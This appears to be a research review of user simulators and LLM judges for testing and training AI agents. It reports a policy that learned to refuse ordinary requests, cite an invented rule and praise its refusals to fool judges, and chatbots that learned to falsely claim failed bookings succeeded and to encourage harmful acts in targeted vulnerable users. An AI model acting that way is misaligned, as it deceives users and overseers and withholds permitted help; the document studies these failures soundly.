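In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) recruited 451 people in the United States to play the customer in 165 τ-Bench tasks, with GPT-5.2 as the agent and three conversations per task. They then had 31 language models play the same customers.

People wrote three words or fewer in 29% of their messages, compared with 1% for GPT-4o playing the user. GPT-4o used polite words in 49% of its messages, compared with 15% for people. In one task, a customer wants to return an air purifier, and the agent asks for a name and postcode. The human customer typed "Daiki Johnson 80273", ran into an authentication error and later couldn't say which order it was. GPT-4o gave the same details in full sentences and needed three turns, compared with eight for the person.

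For each such habit, Zhou and colleagues compute a similarity score,

similarity = 100 × 2 · min(M, H) / (M + H)

where M is the model's rate and H is the human rate. GPT-4o's politeness scores 48 and its use of short messages scores 7. They combine these scores with measures of task success and survey answers into an index from 0 to 100. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another. More capable models weren't reliably more human. Gemini 2.0 Flash (74.7) beat GPT-5 (72.4), and four models that developers had fine-tuned to imitate people scored between 47 and 67.

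The agent completed 63.6% of tasks with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8% with the most favourable one. The human figure may be slightly high, because the researchers filtered the conversations and may have removed some of the more difficult customers. They kept only conversations that a GPT-5 judge accepted as good role-playing with a thoughtful survey. In a check of 51 conversations, the judge rejected 6 of the 40 that a researcher had accepted.

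Simulated users sometimes produced realistic success rates despite behaving unrealistically. When Zhou and colleagues grouped tasks by difficulty and compared success rates within each group, GPT-4o's results differed from people's by 9.6 points on average, compared with 8.1 points between different groups of people. But GPT-4o's communication style scored only 31.5 for similarity, while people scored 87.4.

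The behaviour was also hard to fix with instructions. The researchers told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty and show frustration after errors. On 50 tasks, its share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% for people. But its share of uncertain messages rose from 7% to 13%, compared with 6% for people, and the average gap in success rates grew from 18 points to 29.

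### One agent, many success rates

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, tested how much an agent's success rate depends on which model plays the customer. The agent, always GPT-4o, succeeded on 67.0% of τ-Bench's 115 retail tasks with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer, 67.8% with GPT-4o, 71.3% with Kimi K2 Thinking and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each figure averages three runs, which varied by up to about 3.5 points, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 may have seen the benchmark in training. Even so, a developer who changed the customer model between two releases could mistake the resulting difference for an improvement in the agent.

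To compare simulated users with people, the researchers first had GPT-4o play both sides of every task five times. They picked 18 tasks, three for each number of successes from zero to five. Participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria each completed four of these tasks through a chat window. Most groups had about 40 people.

The agent succeeded 45.2% of the time with US participants, against 50% in simulation. Those averages look close, but they hide larger errors in both directions. The researchers measured these with

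calibration error = Σ wᵢ · |humanᵢ − simulatedᵢ|

where i is a difficulty level and wᵢ is its share of the human conversations. The result was 15.1 points. On tasks that had never succeeded in simulation, people succeeded 30.8% of the time. On tasks that had succeeded 60% of the time, people managed 39.0%.

Some of this error would appear even with a perfect simulated user, because of how the researchers picked the tasks. A task can fail five times through bad luck and then succeed on the sixth. If true success rates were spread evenly between 0% and 100%, tasks with no successes in five runs would succeed about 14% of the time when rerun, and selection alone would produce a calibration error of about 9 points. The real spread is unknown, so this estimate can't be used to correct the 15.1. The simulated average of 50% also results from the selection, because the researchers picked equal numbers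 of tasks at each success level. Zhou and colleagues reduced the problem by setting each task's difficulty from its average success across all their simulators.

Selection is a much weaker explanation for the differences between groups of people, because they all drew from the same 18 tasks:

| Participants | Agent's success | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English, all ages | 50.6% | 11.7 points |
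| US, African American Vernacular English, all ages | 39.4% | 20.3 points |
| US, Standard American English, 18–34 | 49.2% | 13.0 points |
| US, African American Vernacular English, 18–34 | 41.0% | 18.9 points |
| India, 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 points |
| Kenya, 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 points |
| Nigeria, 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 points |

The difference between the two US dialect groups remained after the researchers adjusted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. The differences between countries weren't statistically significant. All the Standard American English speakers were White and all the African American Vernacular English speakers were Black, so the study can't separate dialect from other differences between the groups. The gap was widest among people aged 55 and over, at 52.1% against 33.4%, but the second figure comes from only 22 people.

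Any single simulated success rate would be at least 5.6 points off for one of the two dialect groups. Telling the simulator which group to imitate had mixed results. Giving it an Indian name and a home in Mumbai reduced the calibration error for Indian participants by 7.9 points, but giving it a Kenyan name and a home in Nairobi increased the error for Kenyan participants by 8.6 points.

Conversations with simulated customers also failed for different reasons than conversations with people. The researchers read 45 failed conversations of each kind. They attributed 49% of the failures with simulated customers to the agent alone, but only about 24% of those with people. The customer was responsible for 40% of the failures in the simulated conversations and 62% in the conversations with people. A developer who studied only simulated failures would probably work on the agent's accuracy and neglect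 customers who misunderstand a question or forget part of their request.

The people in both studies were also playing customers, following written instructions. A participant who skips a line may forget to mention the thermostat, which a customer with an unwanted thermostat might not do. Success rates with real customers could therefore differ from those with either simulated users or human participants.

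### Rankings of strong and weak agents

Bodhwani and colleagues tested whether a simulated customer and an LLM judge can together rank agents correctly. They built 25 agents from 14 models by six companies, running most models at two randomness settings. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the customer in about 3,700 conversations from τ²-bench, the successor to τ-Bench. Claude Opus 4.8, which could see the customer's goal and the agent's database actions, then rated each conversation from 1 to 7. The researchers compared its average ratings with verified success, which they measured mainly by checking the database.

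The rank correlation was 0.94. In the 211 pairs of agents whose verified success differed by at least 10 points, the judge preferred the worse agent less than 1% of the time. In the 87 closer pairs, it did so 31% of the time. For example, GPT-5.4 completed 77% of its tasks and Claude Opus 4.6 completed 84%, but the judge gave GPT-5.4 the higher average rating (5.62 against 5.03).

The 31% error rate is uncertain (12% to 50%) because many of the pairs involve the same models. Choosing at random would be wrong half the time. Averaging the ratings of four judges didn't help because the judges tended to make the same mistakes. Declining to rank pairs whose ratings differed by no more than sampling noise reduced the error rate to 15%, but left more than half of the close pairs unranked. Verified success had a standard error of 3 or 4 points for the stronger agents, so a new set of conversations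 might put some of these pairs in a different order.

The judge's ratings and the verified results came from the same simulated conversations, so the correlation of 0.94 shows that the judge could replace the database check when ranking very different agents. It doesn't show that people would rank the agents the same way, because no person talked to any of them. The correlation was 0.93 with GPT-5.4 as the customer, so the result is unlikely to depend on one simulator. Switching to GPT-5.4 did lower average success from 32% to 21% in a smaller test with 216 conversations per simulator.

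Dou and colleagues compared simulated users directly with people. They collected 909 conversations between 107 crowd workers and nine assistants, about half on mathematics problems and half on writing a document. GPT-4o then played each user in a new conversation with the same assistant, and another version of GPT-4o rated it. In the mathematics task, the simulated users wrote 90 words per message, compared with 16 for people.

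The researchers then gave each simulated user a profile that included details such as typical message length, how often the person asked for clarification and what they already understood. A profile covering only how the person interacted worked best for mathematics, where it cut messages to 24 words, while a full profile worked best for documents. The table shows rank correlations between simulated and human ratings. Each of the 27 groups combines one assistant with one difficulty level or document type.

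| Task | 27 groups, no profile | 27 groups, profile | Nine assistants, no profile | Nine assistants, profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics tutoring | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| Document creation | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.22 | 0.37 |

A simulated conversation cost about 10 cents, compared with $5 to $7 for a human one. The profiles clearly improved agreement across the 27 groups, but they made no clear difference to ranking the assistants, which is what most developers want to do. In tutoring, the ranking was already good without the profiles, and with only nine assistants, the fall from 0.97 to 0.88 could easily be chance.

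The ranking for document creation was poor either way, though people rated seven of the nine assistants almost equally, with averages between 8.45 and 8.82 out of 10. An ordinary correlation, which takes the size of the gaps into account, was 0.93 with the full profile, probably because two weak Phi-3 models were far below the rest. As in the test of customer-service agents, the simulation could identify a much worse system but couldn't rank similar ones.

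Profiles may also help partly because they give away information about the result, since GPT-4o wrote each one from the same human conversation that the researchers later used for comparison. If the person seemed frustrated or confused, the assistant may have been partly the cause, and the simulated user would pick this up from the profile. Using profiles based on a person's earlier conversations with other assistants would avoid this. The most human-sounding messages also didn't always produce the ratings closest to people's, so tuning a simulator to sound human may not make it a better test.

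### Satisfied customers and failed tasks

Developers often check an LLM judge by comparing its ratings with people's satisfaction. Bodhwani and colleagues had three people who did not know the outcomes read 150 conversations between agents and simulated customers and rate satisfaction. Two LLM judges' ratings had rank correlations of 0.85 and 0.83 with the readers' ratings, which by the usual standard made the judges ready to use.

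The readers' satisfaction, however, did not predict success. The agent failed the task in 23 of the 40 conversations that readers rated at least 5 out of 7 on average (57.5%), which is almost the same as its failure rate across all 150 conversations (57.3%). One version of the agent, which the researchers had limited to six steps, never completed a task, but its messages sounded helpful until they stopped, and the readers gave it an average rating of 4.6.

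With forty conversations, the margin of error is about 15 points, so a modest connection between satisfaction and success is possible. But across all 150 conversations, the correlation between the two was slightly negative (−0.15), which makes a strong positive connection very unlikely. The readers also had nothing at stake, unlike a customer, who may rate a conversation highly and then feel differently when the refund doesn't arrive.

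A judge is better at identifying failed conversations when it can see the goal and the database actions. In the main test of 25 agents, 40.2% of conversations failed. The failure rate was 20.0% among conversations that a judge with this access rated at least 5 out of 7. It was 32.7% among those rated highly by a judge that read only the conversation and rated it as a shopper might. The second judge's ratings also depended on the customer's persona. Its average satisfaction ratings for anxious and sceptical customers differed by 1.2 points out of 7, although agents did equally well with both.

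Bodhwani and colleagues conclude that satisfaction doesn't show whether the agent did its job, but Zhou and colleagues conclude from a similar disagreement that the automatic check misses much of what users care about. After each conversation in the latter study, the people who had played the customer said whether the agent had completed the task. They called it successful in 70.6% of the conversations that the check had marked as failed, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those it had marked as passed.

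Both explanations are plausible. The automatic check accepts only one final state of the database, so it can fail an agent that solved the problem in another reasonable way. An earlier audit also found faults in some τ-Bench tasks. But a customer can't see the database and may believe an agent that wrongly says it has issued a refund. Someone could settle much of this by comparing the recorded changes with the customer's request in a sample of the disputed conversations.

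Simulated customers also rate conversations more generously than people do. When GPT-5.1 filled in the same survey as people, it rated the agent's human-likeness higher than they did by 55% of the scale, and its overall performance higher by 18%. Its ratings of whether the agent had completed the task were slightly lower than people's.

### Whether people would rely on an answer

Developers may also want to predict how people respond to particular wording. In an earlier experiment called Rel-A.I., 50 people saw a question and the beginning of an AI agent's answer, such as "I'm certain it's" or "I'm not sure it's". They chose whether to rely on the agent's answer or look up the answer themselves. Rel-A.I. reported 15 rates of reliance, one for each combination of five subjects and three levels of certainty.

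Wang and Hu (2026), in *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?*, put the same 90 questions to language models. In the more careful version of their test, the model chose between options A and B, and they averaged its probabilities over both orders. The closest model, Mistral Small, had reliance rates that differed from the human rates by 22.5 points on average. When a mathematics agent sounded certain, people relied on it 90.1% of the time, while Mistral Small relied on it 43.2% of the time.

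The model's estimates of how much the subject mattered were off by 8.3 points on average. Assuming that the subject made no difference would have been more accurate, with an error of 4.6 points. Repeating the experiment with 50 new people would give an error of about 3.5 points if people's choices were independent.

Three of the four models in this version still had rank correlations between 0.84 and 0.88 with the human rates. However, a model can rank most of the 15 rates correctly just by relying on confident answers far more than on hesitant ones, as people did whatever the subject. A rule that ignored the subject and used the average human rate for each level of certainty had a correlation of 0.94. That rule was fitted to the human results, so comparing it with the models isn't fair, but it shows how a few large differences can produce a high correlation.

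In the study's other version, where the models wrote out their decisions, varied personas again had mixed effects. They reduced Phi 3.5's average error on the rates from 37.8 points to 20.0 but raised its error on the differences between subjects from 10.3 to 17.2. The experiment is limited because it tests a single decision instead of a conversation, its largest model had 72 billion parameters, and Rel-A.I.'s individual human choices weren't available. A stronger model might do better, but a developer would need human results to confirm it.

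### Which uses the evidence supports

| Use of a simulated user | What the evidence supports | Systems tested |
|---|---|---|
| Catching a badly broken release | Good support: Bodhwani and colleagues found that the judge rated all four broken versions below the eight working ones | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| Ranking very different systems | Good support within simulation, and some from people in mathematics tutoring | 25 agents up to GPT-5.5; nine assistants from 2024 |
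| Choosing between two similar systems | Little support | The same systems |
| Predicting the success rate with the public | Not without human results for comparison | GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 |
| Comparing how well groups of people are served | No support | GPT-4o |
| Estimating how wording or subject affects reliance | No support | Open models with up to 72 billion parameters |

A developer can often catch a broken release without an LLM judge by checking whether conversations end normally. Bodhwani and colleagues found that this check worked about as well as the judge on versions they had deliberately broken. But it misses most ordinary failures. The conversation ended early in only 3.5% of the 1,485 failures among the 25 agents. In the rest, the agent finished the conversation without doing the job. These uses also depend on nobody training the agent on the simulated scores.

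Most of the systems tested with people are fairly old. GPT-4o dates from May 2024, and the assistants that people rated in Dou and colleagues' study are from the same year. GPT-5.2 is newer, but it is the only agent that people used in Zhou and colleagues' study. The strongest agents in the ranking test, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, were tested only with simulated customers.

Simulation could become more or less accurate as agents improve. A stronger agent might recover when a customer is vague or makes a mistake, which would bring human success rates closer to simulated ones. Or it might stop making its own mistakes but still fail with confused customers, whom simulators rarely imitate well. The gap would then grow.

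## What models learn when the rater or user in training is simulated

Testing an agent on a simulated customer that is too polite gives the wrong success rate. Training the agent on the same customer also makes the behaviour that the customer rewards more common with each round. A reply that was too rare to matter in testing can become the agent's usual reply. Developers often check the trained agent with a second language model, which may give the same faults high ratings.

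### A policy that fooled its gold judge

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, repeated Gao and colleagues' gold-judge experiment with newer models. Their gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model that reasons in writing before it scores an answer from 0 to 9. The experiment had four steps:

1. The gold judge scored about 164,000 answers to a wide range of prompts.
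2. Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters learned to predict those scores. Some gave a score immediately. Others learned to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning, then practised with a reward for getting close to its score.
3. Three policies, including Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, trained for up to 1,200 steps on the scores of one of these fitted judges.
4. The gold judge scored the policies' answers to 1,000 new prompts.

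Every policy trained on a judge without reasoning eventually exploited it. Most reached their judge's top score of 9, while their gold scores rose and then fell, as in Gao and colleagues' experiment. Larger judges delayed the fall, but neither they nor a KL penalty prevented it.

Training with the 4- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges kept raising the gold judge's scores, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. The researchers then read more than 100 outputs from the Llama policy. These outputs refused ordinary requests, cited an invented rule against them and added text praising the refusal. The gold judge's instructions already warned against tricks of this kind, because a preliminary study had produced some. The researchers added warnings about this specific pattern, but the gold judge still failed to detect it.

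The outputs also did well on Arena-Hard, a popular benchmark on which GPT-4.1 compares a system's answers with those of a baseline model. The Llama policy scored 89.6% on creative writing, ahead of Gemini 2.5 (85.2%) and just behind OpenAI's o3 (92.4%), but only 39.1% on hard prompts. Another Llama policy, trained with a reasoning judge that compares pairs of answers, learned similar tricks and scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts, nearly matching o3 on both. The policies that started from Qwen models did less well on Arena-Hard. GPT-4.1 and the gold judge both come from OpenAI, so fooling both is weaker evidence that the tricks work on judges in general than fooling judges from two companies would be.

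### Why the agreement test missed it

Before training any policy, Liu, Yu and colleagues measured how well each fitted judge agreed with the gold judge on 738 answers. On their scale, 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

| Fitted judge | Agreement with the gold judge | Policies' gold score by the end of training |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Fell |
| 14B, no reasoning, with checklists from the gold judge | 89.7 | Fell |
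| 8B, reasoning learned without the gold judge's examples | 86.0 | Fell |
| 4B, reasoning learned from the gold judge's examples | 85.9 | Kept rising |
| 8B, reasoning learned from the gold judge's examples | 89.3 | Kept rising |

Agreement poorly predicted the results of training. Training with the judge that had the highest agreement produced policies whose gold scores collapsed, and the policy that fooled GPT-4.1 came from training with the judge that had the lowest.

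The test answers came from language models that nobody had trained against these judges. Suppose one in 100,000 of the starting policy's answers contains the beginnings of a trick that fools the judges. A test with 738 answers has less than a 1% chance of including such an answer. Training for 1,200 steps generates at least 1.2 million answers, so about 12 would contain the beginnings of the trick even if training didn't make it more common.

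Adding the deceptive refusals to the test wouldn't have revealed the reasoning judges' mistake either. The test uses the gold judge's scores as the correct answers, and the gold judge also rated the refusals highly, so the reasoning judges' high scores would have counted as correct.

Liu and colleagues conclude that a fitted judge needs the gold judge's reasoning to produce policies that the gold judge rates highly. Their results could also be explained by shared weaknesses. A judge that imitates the gold judge's reasoning may acquire its weaknesses, so that a policy can exploit both judges with the same trick. The judges without reasoning may have had different weaknesses, and the gold judge could detect when policies exploited them. If so, the falling gold scores were more useful to a developer than the rising ones, because they showed that something had gone wrong.

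### When the second judge makes the same mistakes

A second judge catches exploitation only where its errors differ from those of the judge used in training. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured the overlap for three recent models from different companies: GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. On 400 pairs from RewardBench, each was right 91–93% of the time, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. If two judges have the same error rate e and an error correlation of ρ, then

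chance that the second is wrong when the first is wrong = e + ρ · (1 − e)

At an error rate of 8%, the second judge would miss 8% of the first one's mistakes if their errors were independent, and about 60% if their errors had a correlation of 0.56.

More capable models seem to share more of their mistakes. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found a strong positive relationship between models' capability and the similarity of their errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found the same, and also found that models from the same developer share more errors. But Hossain and colleagues found that errors were about as correlated between leading models from different companies (0.42) as among three Gemini models (0.40). Switching to another company's judge may therefore add little protection against shared errors. Pairing a leading model with a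 small open one reduced the correlation to 0.07, but the small models were right only 66% of the time.

Some of this overlap may come from mistakes in the benchmark. If 3% of its labels were wrong, good judges would all appear to err on those pairs. Two judges that each made independent errors on 5% of pairs would show an error correlation of 0.33. Hossain and colleagues found that adding wrong labels hardly changed the correlation among ten small judges. But those judges make far more errors than the leading models, so a few bad labels would affect their correlation much less.

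These correlations also describe ordinary answers, but a trained policy produces answers that at least one judge overrates. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) warns that measuring a judge's accuracy on a fixed benchmark does not replace testing it on outputs from a policy optimised against it.

### Training on simulated approval

Simulated users can provide the reward as well as the conversation. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues studied what might happen if a company trained a chatbot directly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. They started with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that already had safety training, and used other language models to play the users. In each round, they collected conversations and ratings, then trained the Llama model to make approved replies more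 likely and disapproved ones less likely.

In one setting, a simulated user wanted to book a trip, but the policy's booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Simulated users tended to disapprove when the policy admitted the error, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded or to talk the user out of the trip. In another setting, simulated users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as return to drug use, and approved when it encouraged them. Within a few rounds, the chatbot learned to give this encouragement.

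The researchers then made only 2% of the therapy users reward harmful replies. The policy learned to give harmful replies to those users and appropriate ones to nearly everyone else.

A policy can learn to target particular users when the conversation reveals who is likely to approve. Suppose 2% of users are vulnerable, and a harmful reply earns +1 from them and −1 from anyone else. Giving it to everyone would earn −0.96 on average, so the policy does best by giving it only to users who are more likely than not to be vulnerable. A clue shown by 95% of vulnerable users and 5% of others wouldn't be enough, because only 28% of the users who showed it would be vulnerable. If just 1% of others showed it, the share would be 66%, and targeting would increase the reward.

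The experiment included fairly clear clues about which users were vulnerable. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote background descriptions implying that vulnerable users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and that other users were independent. Targeting also emerged when the descriptions didn't imply gullibility, but the clues in real conversations may still be weaker.

Williams and colleagues tried two kinds of mitigation. The first mixed standard safety examples into the training data. Even when these made up 75% of the data, harmful behaviour in the therapy setting fell only slightly, though scores on tests of sycophancy and toxicity improved. Those tests were already poor at detecting the problem, since the policy that targeted 2% of users scored about the same on them as the original model.

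They also had GPT-4o-mini remove conversations it considered harmful before each round of training. They tried filtering with a general instruction, written principles, and a five-point harm scale, and also tried using the rejected conversations as examples of what not to do. Filtering often reduced harm, but no version was clearly best. In the booking setting, filtering stopped the policy from lying about bookings, but the policy steered users away from booking more often, which was harder to detect. In the therapy setting, the filter removed most harmful conversations, but the policy still learned to be harmful from the borderline ones that got through.

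Williams and colleagues say their simulated ratings don't represent real users in every setting, though they find them plausible for some minorities of users. They also call one setting unrealistic, in which users who follow harmful advice then have a good experience. They didn't test real users, citing cost and ethical problems. The effect wasn't limited to one model, since Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters also became more harmful.

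The evidence cited from people is Wen and colleagues' disputed study of misleading answers. OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update is closer to the simulated scenario because its training used real users' ratings. Neither case shows whether a model trained on real ratings would learn to single out a vulnerable minority of users, and published tests of this are hard to find.

### Assistants that also worked better for people

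Training with simulated users has also produced assistants that real users preferred. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, wanted an assistant to ask useful questions instead of guessing what the user meant. Rewarding each reply separately discourages questions, because a question doesn't complete any of the task. In their method, GPT-4o-mini plays the user and continues the conversation for a few turns, and the reward depends on how the conversation turns out:

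reward = task success − length penalty + LLM judge's rating

A program or judge scores task success by comparing the final document, code or solution with a reference. The length penalty grows with the amount of text up to a limit of 1, and the judge rates qualities such as engagement from 0 to 1. In one case, a user asked for code to split a text file into words. An assistant that guessed the details wrote more at first but ended up with faulty code, while one that asked about them wrote code that passed every test.

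Wu and colleagues then had 201 crowd workers write a document with one of three assistants. Satisfaction was 17.6% higher with the trained assistant, and people spent 10.4% less time than with the untrained model. They spent 15.6% less time than with a version that was only given instructions to ask questions, which often asked unnecessary ones. The method as a whole helped people, but the researchers didn't vary the simulated user, so the results don't show how much the simulation contributed.

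In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained copies of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen assistant with the same judges and algorithm, changing only the simulated user. One simulator was a 14-billion-parameter model instructed to play a user. Another was the same model after training on real users' messages from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT's models. In a human study, 283 people worked on a piece of writing with two assistants side by side and chose the better reply at each turn.

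| Comparison | Win rate with people | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with the role-playing user, against the untrained assistant | 50.6% | 46.5–54.9% |
| Trained with the WildChat user, against the untrained assistant | 58.1% | 54.3–61.8% |
| Trained with the WildChat user, against trained with the role-playing user | 57.3% | 53.4–61.1% |

When the role-playing simulator played the user, training with it raised the judges' score for the assistant from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100, yet people saw no improvement. When the WildChat simulator played the user, the same assistant scored 72.9, compared with 82.5 for the assistant trained with that simulator. Testing the first assistant on an unfamiliar simulator therefore put the two in the right order. But it still overstated the first assistant's progress, because 72.9 was 12 points above the untrained assistant's score. The same judges had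 supplied the training reward, so the assistant may have learned their preferences too.

Suh and colleagues also used separate judges on WildBench, a benchmark built from real conversations. The assistant trained with the role-playing user beat the untrained one 55.4% of the time. Using real opening messages and varied personas raised its win rate to 61.3%, below the 68.4% for training with the WildChat user. Replacing the role-playing model with larger, newer ones brought no significant gain, while a larger WildChat simulator raised the rate to 75.0%. They suspect that a larger model learns more from people's messages. The human results are stronger evidence, because WildBench comes from the same source as the WildChat simulator's training data, which may favour that simulator.

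M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, found another way to make the reward harder to exploit. They took detailed descriptions of photographs, removed up to 15 details from each and rewrote the rest as a short request. The assistant, a Qwen model with 8 billion parameters, asked questions and then wrote a full description for an image generator. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite played the user, who knew the full description but answered only what the assistant asked. The same model then judged whether the assistant's final description contained each missing detail:

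reward = missing details recovered / details removed

If the pipeline removes four details, such as the colour of a car and the position of a cat, and the assistant recovers three, the reward is 0.75. For each request, training compared 32 conversations and reinforced those that scored above the average. The assistant would recover a detail it could guess without asking in most of the 32, so recovering that detail did little to raise a conversation's score above the average.

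On new requests with a simulated user, the trained assistant recovered 78.2% of the missing details, up from 27.7% before training. When it couldn't ask questions, it recovered 13.6%, about the same as the untrained model's 14.8%. The gain therefore came from asking questions, not from guessing better or filling the description with possibilities.

In a preregistered study, 76 people used both versions of the assistant across 456 sessions, trying to reproduce a photograph in each. They could stop answering questions whenever they liked. With the trained assistant, the images matched the photographs more closely, as measured by an embedding model, and people answered fewer questions and spent less time. Training with an impatient simulated user, who sometimes stopped early, gave no clear advantage in simulation, even when the test user was also impatient.

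In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026), assistants improved with every simulator tested. Rewards taken directly from the simulated user worked better than rewards from a separate judge and needed much less computation. A Gemini 3.1 Pro judge measured these gains using checklists, so they are weaker evidence than gains measured with people.

### What separated the successes from the failures

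| Training design | Simulated user | What earned reward | Evidence from people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu, Yu and colleagues | None | A fitted judge's score | The researchers' own reading exposed the deception |
| Williams and colleagues | Prompted language model | The simulated user's approval | None |
| Suh and colleagues, role-playing user | Prompted language model | Two judges' scores | No clear gain |
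| Suh and colleagues, WildChat user | Model trained on real users' messages | The same two judges' scores | 58.1% win rate |
| Wu and colleagues | Prompted language model | Match with a reference, brevity and a judge's rating | 17.6% higher satisfaction |
| M R and colleagues | Prompted language model with the full description | Missing details recovered | Closer matches with fewer questions |

A reward seems safer when it depends on something the policy can't change by persuasion. M R and colleagues set the missing details before the conversation began, and Wu and colleagues based part of their reward on a reference. By contrast, the booking agent in Williams and colleagues' study only had to convince the user it had succeeded, and the policies in Liu and colleagues' study could raise their scores by adding text that influenced the judge.

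A fixed reference isn't always necessary. Suh and colleagues' reward came entirely from judges' opinions, and the WildChat version still helped people. The judges knew the user's goal, which the assistant had to infer from the conversation, but this was also true of the version that didn't help. The difference between the two must therefore come from the more realistic simulated user.

The amount of training may also matter. The Llama policy's use of its deceptive strategy rose sharply only after at least 700 steps, while M R and colleagues trained for at most 300 and kept the version that did best on separate requests. Steps in the two studies aren't equivalent, but longer training might reveal exploits in the successful designs too. The simplest test would be to continue training and have people compare several later versions with the one they kept.

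The human studies also couldn't have detected the kind of targeting that Williams and colleagues found. If 2% of people are vulnerable, a study of 283 people would include about six of them, and a study of 76 would include one or two. An assistant that misled only those few could still have won both comparisons. The tasks were writing documents and describing photographs, which gave an assistant little opportunity to encourage a harmful habit.

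## Using a small human sample to check and correct simulated raters

A judge that favours long answers will give the wrong win rate no matter how many answers it rates. But if people rate a few hundred of the same items (the human audit sample), a developer can estimate the judge's average error and subtract it.

### Subtracting the average error

Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced the standard method, prediction-powered inference (PPI), in 2023. In its simplest form,

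estimate = average machine rating over N items + average of (human − machine) over n audited items

The first average is precise because N can be very large, but it includes the judge's bias. The second estimates that bias with the sign reversed. When the two are added, the judge's ratings cancel in expectation and leave the average human rating, whatever causes the judge's errors. For this to work, the audited items must be a random sample of the same kind of items that the judge rates.

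Suppose a company compares a new chatbot with its old one. A judge that likes long answers rates 10,000 pairs and picks the new version 61% of the time. People and the judge both rate another 400 pairs:

| | Judge picks new | Judge picks old | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People pick new | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| People pick old | 60 | 140 | 200 |
| Total | 240 | 160 | 400 |

The judge agrees with people on 80% of the audited pairs, but it picks the new version in 60% of them, while people pick it in 50%. Correcting for this 10-point gap lowers the estimated win rate from 61% to 51%, a change far larger than the judge's one-point margin of error.

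The correction adds some noise of its own. A later version, PPI++, reduces this by giving the judge a weight, λ:

estimate = human average + λ · (machine average over N − machine average over n)

With λ at 0, the estimate ignores the judge, and with λ at 1, it matches the first formula. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, give the best weight as

λ = Cov(human, machine) / [(1 + n/N) · Var(machine)]

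It comes to 0.60 here, so the estimate is 50 + 0.60 × 1 = 50.6%. The margin of error is 3.9 points, compared with 4.4 for simple PPI and 4.9 for the 400 human labels alone.

### What the judge adds to each human label

With the best weight and unlimited machine ratings, the variance of the estimate is

Var(human) · (1 − ρ²) / n

where ρ is the correlation between human and machine ratings. Human labels alone give Var(human)/n, so the judge makes n human labels worth n/(1 − ρ²):

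| Correlation ρ | Worth of one human label | Share of human labels saved |
|---|---|---|
| 0.18 | 1.03 | 3% |
| 0.6 | 1.56 | 36% |
| 0.8 | 2.78 | 64% |
| 0.95 | 10.3 | 90% |

In the chatbot example ρ is 0.61, so the 400 human labels are worth about 640.

The correlation has to be with the quantity the developer wants to know. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, compare machine translation systems, so they correlate differences in scores. If people rate one system's translation of a sentence 10 points above another's, a useful metric also scores it much higher. The squared correlation is the share of human labels saved. A negatively correlated metric also helps, because λ becomes negative and reverses the metric's score differences.

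The developer must also estimate λ from the audit sample. With few labels and a weak judge, errors in that estimate can cancel the small gain.

### A judge that agreed with people and hardly helped

How often a simulated rater agrees with people is a poor guide to the correlation between its verdicts and theirs. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?*, Xu and Sun (2026) had GPT-5.2 judge 39,716 comparisons that people had voted on at LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena). It agreed with the human vote 68.34% of the time. They wanted to estimate how often GPT-4-1106-Preview beats other models. On the 5,360 comparisons that included that model, agreement was higher, at 72.05%, but the correlation between the human and machine verdicts on whether that model won was only 0.18.

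People preferred GPT-4-1106-Preview in 76% of these comparisons. A judge that always picked it would have agreed with people more often than GPT-5.2 did, while providing no information. The published figures imply that GPT-5.2 picked it about 81% of the time. If GPT-5.2's choices had been unrelated to people's, the two would have agreed on about 66% of comparisons, so it improved on chance by only six percentage points. Combining its labels with 500 human labels gives an estimate about as precise as 517 human labels would give alone. Simple PPI, which fixes λ at 1, would give an estimate with about 50% more variance than one from the human labels alone.

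The correlation of 0.18 doesn't describe the whole dataset. If people and GPT-5.2 each picked the first answer half the time, 68% agreement would correspond to a correlation of about 0.37. A judge can be more useful for one question than for another.

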